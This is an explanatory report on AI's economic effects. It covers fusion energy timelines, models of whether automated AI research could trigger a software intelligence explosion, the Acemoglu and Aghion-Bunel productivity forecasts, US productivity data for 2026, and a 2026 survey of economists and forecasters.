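### Physics, price or supply

Technical progress in fusion could be sudden. A single experiment will probably show for the first time that a fusion machine can generate more electricity than it uses, and the result might surprise nearly everyone. The price of fusion power is much less likely to fall suddenly, because early plants will be expensive and builders will need to complete many of them before costs fall far. Even solar, one of the fastest-improving energy technologies, took ten years to become 80% cheaper. Installed supply would change most slowly. If the first plant opens in the early 2030s, even optimistic growth would leave fusion with a small share of the world's electricity in the mid-2040s.

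An energy breakthrough within 20 years would therefore most likely make the energy supply grow faster rather than jump suddenly. A single data center could still gain suddenly if a reactor opened next door. For the economy as a whole, forecasters who want to allow for abundant energy have better reason to extend the trends in solar panels and batteries, which factories already mass-produce, than to pick a date for fusion.

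## AI systems that do AI research: could efficiency gains feed on themselves?

Power plants and chip factories take years to build, but a laboratory can use a better algorithm on its existing chips almost immediately. If AI systems find such algorithms, the laboratory can use the improved systems to look for more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software for this reason. A software intelligence explosion is what would happen if this cycle kept accelerating by itself with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. It is the main way that efficiency gains could keep speeding up AI without new chips or power. Whether it can happen depends on whether each gain speeds up research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

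### The research equation

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

**growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ / (technology level)^β**

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β (beta) for ideas getting harder to find. If both equal 1, the growth rate halves each time the technology level doubles, unless research effort doubles too. A team of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower progress. Industries from farming to computer chips have kept up their pace only by adding researchers.

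AI could change this because research effort would grow along with the technology. If AI systems do all the research at a laboratory and a new algorithm halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1.

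Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test in 2025. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research, and compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares published estimates, lists their range for r as 1 to 4. Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1.

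Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

That timetable depends on an estimated λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is odd, because researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. The estimate of r may also be too high. Compute grew quickly in the years these estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains credited to research may have depended on that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, those gains would be smaller.

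### The ceiling set by bottleneck tasks

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects that the standard equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. It implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides research into many tasks. AI's capability is the share of those tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much research output it produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

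Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and L human researchers do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, total research output cannot exceed

**ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))**

where σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. If σ is 0, it cannot make up for it at all. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, which then get ten times as much labor as before. Research output can therefore rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which he took from *GATE*, and it gives a much higher ceiling.

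| Share of research tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times human-only output | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. The 0.61 comes from models of the whole economy, which draw on how easily machines replace workers across it. The two columns hardly differ when AI can do only a quarter of the tasks, but they differ more than a thousandfold when it can do 99%.

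Laboratories would often fall short of the ceiling because their AI labor is limited. If a laboratory has 100 human researchers and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more, its research output cannot exceed that of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks its AI can do. When AI learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them. The laboratory needs more efficient AI to get more labor out of those chips, and more capable AI so that the tasks left to humans do not delay the rest of the research.

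### Two returns, and the lower one decides

Tadepalli defines a return for each kind of improvement. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, because the lower one determines the pace in the long run.

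He estimated the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5x a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4x a year. In logarithms, that is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He then estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks. By his estimates, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

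| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1 and AI progress exploded. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, much of which is weak.

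The capability estimate, for instance, is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Including every task longer than one hour would have given a capability return of about 1.4. METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of real research work.

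The efficiency return matters more because it was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of that rate. Three are between 2.5x and 3.2x a year, and the fourth is 1.09x because it leaves out improvements whose value depends on the scale of training. Excluding the fourth estimate would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.26, while using it alone would lower the return to about 0.1.

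### How much acceleration a return of 1.07 gives

Once the model has run long enough to approach its limit, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by

**2^(r − 1)**

where r is the lower of the two returns. At r = 1.07, this comes to 2^0.07, or about 1.05, so progress becomes 5% faster with each doubling. At r = 0.45, the bottom of the interval for efficiency, it comes to 0.68, so progress becomes 32% slower. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much cumulative research, AI would be improving 1.6 times as fast as at the start in the first case, and only 2% as fast in the second.

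An explosion at r = 1.07 would therefore be hard to tell apart from steady growth for a very long time. Cumulative research would have to double 47 times before progress became ten times as fast, and AI would probably reach some physical limit long before that. At r = 1.39, the average behind Chan and colleagues' timetable, it would take only 8.5 doublings, so forecasters need to consider how far r is above 1 as well as whether it is.

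In the same model, a breakthrough in chips or energy would not change either return, because neither depends on how many chips a laboratory has. A new chip that let a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers on the same power could speed up research at once, but it would not make a fading process self-sustaining. Nor would a one-off gain in algorithmic efficiency. To start an explosion that would not otherwise happen, a breakthrough would have to raise the return itself, so that every later round of research produced more.

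### Compute for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers. Real laboratories also need chips to test ideas, and he lists compute for experiments among the model's critical omissions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models.

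AI labor could become far more plentiful than experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If future systems can match expert researchers using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But if it had only enough compute for ten large experiments at a time, these systems could choose the experiments more carefully but would still have to wait for the results.

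Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is 0 if neither can replace the other and above 1 if they replace each other easily. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. When they instead counted compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The first result would allow a software intelligence explosion, but under the second, a shortage of experiments would stop it.

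The right figure depends on how much laboratories can learn from small experiments. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is a reason to doubt that they can learn much. But researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better algorithms do not remove the obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for both by the same proportion.

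METR has tested a smaller version of the problem by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed, but they kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' progress data come from a single run, so they are only an early sign that AI may use up the easy ideas and then get stuck.

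### The length of each cycle

Each round of improvement also takes time. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next three would take a year, six months and three months, and an infinite number of doublings would fit within four years. Equations like Jones's can produce this result because they treat improvement as continuous.

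In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that speed cannot become infinite in a finite time if each cycle has a minimum length. If no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings in the example take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year. This is still extremely fast, but the doubling time would stop shrinking unless each cycle also brought a larger gain. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Laboratories can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further, though nobody knows how far this can go.

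### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues estimated the loop's present strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, revised in September 2026. Their condition multiplies three links:

**return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1**

They set the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about 3x a year. For the third link, they found that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds around 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For efficiency gains to feed on themselves, the middle link therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, which means a model that scores one point higher would have to raise a laboratory's research effort by at least about 15%.

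To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model, estimated that it made them four times as productive. Taking that at face value gives

**ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9% per point**

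That is well below 15%, and the true figure is probably lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also depends on compute, so making staff four times as productive does not quadruple research output.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate that counts all kinds of software progress puts algorithmic efficiency growth at 10x a year instead of 3x. With that figure, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so even a 9% gain would be enough. The economists' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seems more likely than not, but one better measurement could change it.

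An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first 12 points and 2.7-fold over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent gains would be about 25% a point. There are some signs of such a change. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

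In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Both forecasts came before most of the evidence that the feedback loop was strengthening.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of how much research AI now does. It divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

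The index gives a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that people still lead fell from about 99% to 74% in five or six months. If this share matched the share of tasks only people can do, and software accounted for 46% of the change, the capability return would be between 0.8 and 1.0, far below his 3.45. But a laboratory may not hand over everything its AI can do, and half a year at one company is a short record. Still, the comparison suggests that time horizons may overstate how quickly research tasks pass to AI. Anthropic has not published its task list or individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of work AI has taken over.

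Other company figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear change in the pace of AI progress between late 2024 and June 2026. Laboratories may have needed the extra output just to maintain that pace because ideas had become harder to find, or much of the new code may have mattered little.

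AI systems still fail at some ordinary parts of AI research. OpenAI found that GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Tasks like these would keep the overall speedup in research small even if AI wrote all the code.

To tell whether efficiency gains are starting to feed on themselves, forecasters would need figures that companies rarely publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report these figures. Anthropic's index will probably keep rising whether or not research speeds up, so a change in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would be better evidence.

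### Faster AI research and the rest of the economy

AI research could accelerate without much effect on productivity elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so AI systems can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Feedback in biology and in much office work is slower and harder to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and suggests that the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

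The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Algorithmic efficiency would double, perhaps within a few months, and then stop improving until somebody found a way to make the other process more efficient. A forecaster who saw only the first few months could not distinguish this from the start of an explosion.

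## Two ten-year productivity forecasts from one formula: Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Faster AI research would raise productivity elsewhere only if firms used the resulting systems for ordinary work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over ten years. In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into his formula and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

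### How the formula works

Suppose an economy spends $100 to produce everything it makes. Of that, $5 goes on tasks for which firms use AI, and AI makes those tasks 20% cheaper. The economy saves $1, so it can make the same goods with 1% fewer inputs, or about 1% more goods with the same inputs. TFP therefore rises by about 1%. For small changes in general,

**TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on them**

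Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu split each factor in two. The share of affected tasks is the share that AI could do or speed up (the "exposed" tasks) multiplied by the fraction of those where using AI would be profitable. The cost saving is the saving on labor multiplied by labor's share of costs, because the formula assumes that AI saves only workers' time. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the forecasts, on a logarithmic scale.

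| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks for which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |

The two multiplications are

**Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%**

**Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%**

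Both are total gains over ten years, so dividing by ten gives roughly 0.07 and 0.68 points a year.

### Why the inputs differ

Exposure accounts for almost half of the gap. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could greatly shorten. GPT-4 had only just come out, so the study reflects what AI could do then. Aghion and Bunel relied on an International Monetary Fund study based on the abilities people need for their work, which put exposure in the United States at about 60%. That study did not weight tasks by their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference. Another study of individual tasks found exposure of 18.5% in advanced countries, so the 60% depends heavily on the method. Using 60% in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else would triple his forecast to 0.2 percentage points a year.

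Both forecasts start from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, to estimate the share of tasks where AI is profitable. At the costs of the time, US firms could profitably use it for only 23% of vision tasks. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel point out that this assumes AI will not get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling about 22% a year, and in the study's scenarios, a decline at that rate would make AI profitable for about half of those tasks after ten years.

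Breakthroughs in energy or computing would affect the formula mainly through this input, and they would have to be very large to matter. A 22% annual fall makes computing 12 times cheaper in ten years. In the study's fastest scenario, costs halve every year and fall about 1,000-fold, which raises the profitable share to 80%. Aghion and Bunel's ten-year gain would then be 10.9% instead of 6.8%, so the additional 85-fold fall in costs adds only about 0.4 points a year. Free electricity would add far less. Electricity is about 13% of the cost of running AI chips, so making it free would lower that cost by less than seven months of the 22% trend.

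The savings on labor come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain for customer-service staff and a 40% gain for analysts. For the customer-service staff, Aghion and Bunel used the gain after a few months with the tool, when it had risen to about 25%. They also added an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested too narrow a task. Their average was about 40%.

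A high estimate of exposure makes a high estimate of savings less plausible. The experiments tested jobs that suited AI, and if AI can help with 60% of the economy's tasks rather than 20%, it probably helps less with the additional ones. But AI systems have improved a great deal since these experiments, so even a savings estimate of 40% could prove too low for some jobs.

Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining first the lowest and then the highest inputs they considered plausible. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but they calculated it from one chosen combination of inputs and did not assign probabilities to the others.

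### The OECD and Penn Wharton estimates

Two well-known estimates fall between these forecasts, one from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The figures below for both estimates come from a table by Apollo Academy (2026), an investment firm's research site. The table gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, which contradicts their paper, so its other figures may also be imprecise.

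| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | About 0.15, with a peak of 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.5% by 2035 |
| OECD | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 to 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches computers | 0.8 | 8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches electricity | 1.3 | 14% |

The last two rows come from historical comparisons, not the formula. Aghion and Bunel asked what would happen if AI raised labor productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States after 1995, or as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s.

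If US productivity grew 2.2% a year without AI, output per hour would be 24% higher after ten years. Acemoglu's forecast would raise that gain to 25%, and Aghion and Bunel's would raise it to 33%. Statisticians could probably never detect the effect Acemoglu forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its growth figure for the third quarter of 2025 by four times his annual effect.

### What a breakthrough would do to the forecast

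The formula cannot predict a sudden change. Forecasters choose its inputs in advance, so a breakthrough raises the result only if they change one of them. If better AI doubled both the share of tasks it affects and the cost saving on those tasks, the gain would quadruple, because the formula multiplies the two.

Acemoglu's gain rises from 0.66% to 2.7%, still less than 0.3 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's rises to 27%:

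**(2 × 0.30) × (2 × 0.228) = 0.27**

That adds about 2.4 points a year over ten years. If labor productivity gained as much as TFP, its growth would roughly double, from 2.2% to 4.6%. The same breakthrough would be hard to notice under the lower forecast.

This example also involves larger changes than the formula can handle accurately. The formula weights each task by its share of costs before AI made it cheaper, but large savings change those shares. Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 30% of costs. If firms need every task in fixed proportions, the other tasks become bottlenecks, because their 70% of the original costs remains however cheap the affected tasks become. If firms can use more of the cheap tasks in place of expensive ones, they gain more. The figures in the last column are for firms that keep spending 30% of their budget on the affected tasks and buy more of them as the price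 falls.

| Fall in the cost of the affected tasks | Gain by the formula | Gain with fixed proportions | Gain with constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| 99% | 30% | 42% | 298% |

At a saving of 23%, about what Aghion and Bunel assume, it hardly matters how easily firms could substitute one task for another. If AI did these tasks almost for free, output might rise by less than half or nearly quadruple, depending on how easy that substitution was. In the doubling example, the formula gives a gain of 27%, compared with 38% if tasks are used in fixed proportions and 44% if each task's share of spending stays constant.

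Even a correct ten-year total doesn't show when the gain will arrive. The ten years are an assumption about how long firms take to adopt AI, and dividing the total by ten spreads the gain evenly over that period. If a breakthrough came in year seven and firms adopted it within two years, most of the decade's productivity growth could come near the end. Slower adoption would push much of the gain beyond the decade.

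The formula also has no term for new kinds of work or for faster invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu therefore leaves out AI's most important effects. According to the essay, just using more computing in research could double the rate of productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel didn't estimate the effect of faster invention either, but they expect it to raise growth permanently, whereas the gain from automating existing tasks ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. AI can speed up part of invention, for example by suggesting millions of new materials, but scientists still have to test them.

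Aghion and Bunel also think their forecast could be too high, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out. They think something similar helped end the productivity boom that computers had brought.

### US productivity in late 2026

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked hardly changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the full year, it grew only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The increase of 0.7 percentage points is about as large as Aghion and Bunel's forecast, but the faster growth began three years before OpenAI released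 ChatGPT.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They published in November but did most of the analysis in June, so they made little use of the newest data. They still think AI will probably bring large and lasting gains.

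Changes in the workforce may explain part of the pickup. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and ten produce $50,000, for an average of $95,000. If five of the ten leave, the average rises 2.5%, although nobody has become more productive.

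The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates a version of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this measure grew just 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. TFP for a single year is a noisy residual, so this figure doesn't rule out a modest contribution from AI, but it is hard to reconcile with a productivity boom.

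### Signs that AI is already helping

Some economists read the same period more optimistically. In February 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford AI expert's claim that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investments, the rising part of the J-curve. A month later, Imas changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data and concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI gains were starting to show. But growth has not continued to accelerate, and the past year's 2.1% is slightly below the average since 2019.

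Differences between industries provide better evidence than the national total. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Productivity had grown unusually fast in the industries whose workers saved the most time, and adding data for the third quarter of 2025 made the relationship slightly stronger. Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, finds this promising but warns that workers may not use the time they save to produce more. Innovative industries that would have sped up anyway may also have adopted AI sooner.

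Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found no such change when they made a simpler comparison, sorting industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trend in each group stayed fairly steady. Groups this broad could hide an effect confined to a few industries. That would fit Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, who found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that adopted more AI also grew faster, but adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry added to the national total.

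Acemoglu's estimate of how widely firms will use AI may already be too low. His inputs imply that after ten years AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks (20% × 23%). According to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news report on Federal Reserve research, American workers already use AI in just under 6% of their working hours. The comparison is loose because working hours are not the same as tasks weighted by their value, and using AI doesn't always save money.

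If those hours brought the cost saving Acemoglu assumed, TFP would already be about 0.9% higher. But Realtid puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. AI may be spreading faster than Acemoglu expected but saving less per use.

### What firms report and expect

Nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

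The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. This is at the upper end of the OECD's range and about seven times Acemoglu's rate. They expect output to rise 0.8% and employment to fall 0.7%, so almost half of the expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. Employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives may be too optimistic, since hardly any of them noticed an effect in the previous three years.

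Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI and that labor productivity had risen, most of all in finance and highly skilled services. The team's August summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), reports that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains also seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. The task formula would leave out much of this because it counts only cost savings on existing work.

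### Growth from building and growth from using

AI can raise GDP before it makes any firm more productive, because building and equipping data centers counts as output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. As Mint notes, such calculations don't subtract imported equipment. If an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, and US GDP doesn't change.

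In a rough estimate that subtracts imports, Soto and colleagues found that software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026. The contribution varied widely between quarters because a surge in imported computers could offset much of the investment. They describe the economy as in a "buildout phase".

Construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. Suppose AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises from $400 billion to $700 billion in one year, and imports supply $200 billion of the increase. The remaining $100 billion adds about 0.3% to GDP. If investment stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth. Growth from using AI can continue after construction levels off, as more firms adopt it and find better uses for it.

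A breakthrough in energy could therefore raise GDP early for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. If developers could suddenly power as many data centers as they could afford, they would probably build more at once, and the construction would raise GDP. Labor productivity might rise too, since data centers count as capital. To tell whether the new data centers were making other firms more productive, forecasters would need to look at TFP outside the technology industry, or at whether productivity had begun to grow faster in industries heavily exposed to AI than in others.

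## The 2026 survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast US growth and explain their reasoning, whereas Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, put inputs of his own choosing into one formula. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

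The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 121 (2.5%) are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which slightly lowered the growth forecasts. Weighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between economists who will spend a working day on questions about AI and those who won't.

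### Three versions of AI in 2030

Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
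- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation and practical difficulties could delay adoption.

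Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Each respondent then forecast average growth over two periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. They made an unconditional forecast, which reflected everything they believed, and one forecast for each scenario.

### What each group expects

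The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth. For GDP, the range in parentheses is between the median 10th- and 90th-percentile forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid scenario | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| GDP, 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
| GDP, 2025–29, rapid | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) |
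| GDP, 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) |
| GDP, 2045–49, rapid | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| TFP, 2025–29, unconditional | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| TFP, 2025–29, rapid | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| TFP, 2045–49, unconditional | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| TFP, 2045–49, rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect the economy to grow only about one percentage point faster than it otherwise would. Growth of 3.5% would be high by recent standards but lower than the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

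The effect on labor productivity is larger. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast productivity growth of 4.0% a year for 2045–49, compared with 2.5% when they assume no particular scenario. At 4.0% a year, output per hour would rise 80% in 15 years. AI experts forecast 5.0%, which would double it in that time. GDP would grow more slowly than output per hour because fewer people would work. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050.

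Economists can expect impressive AI and ordinary growth at the same time because they think most AI progress will add little to GDP. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by probability, these give

**0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%**

which matches the unconditional forecast. If the probability of the rapid scenario doubled to 28%, and the other two shrank in proportion, the result would rise by only about 0.1 points.

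### Adoption, power and chips in the written reasons

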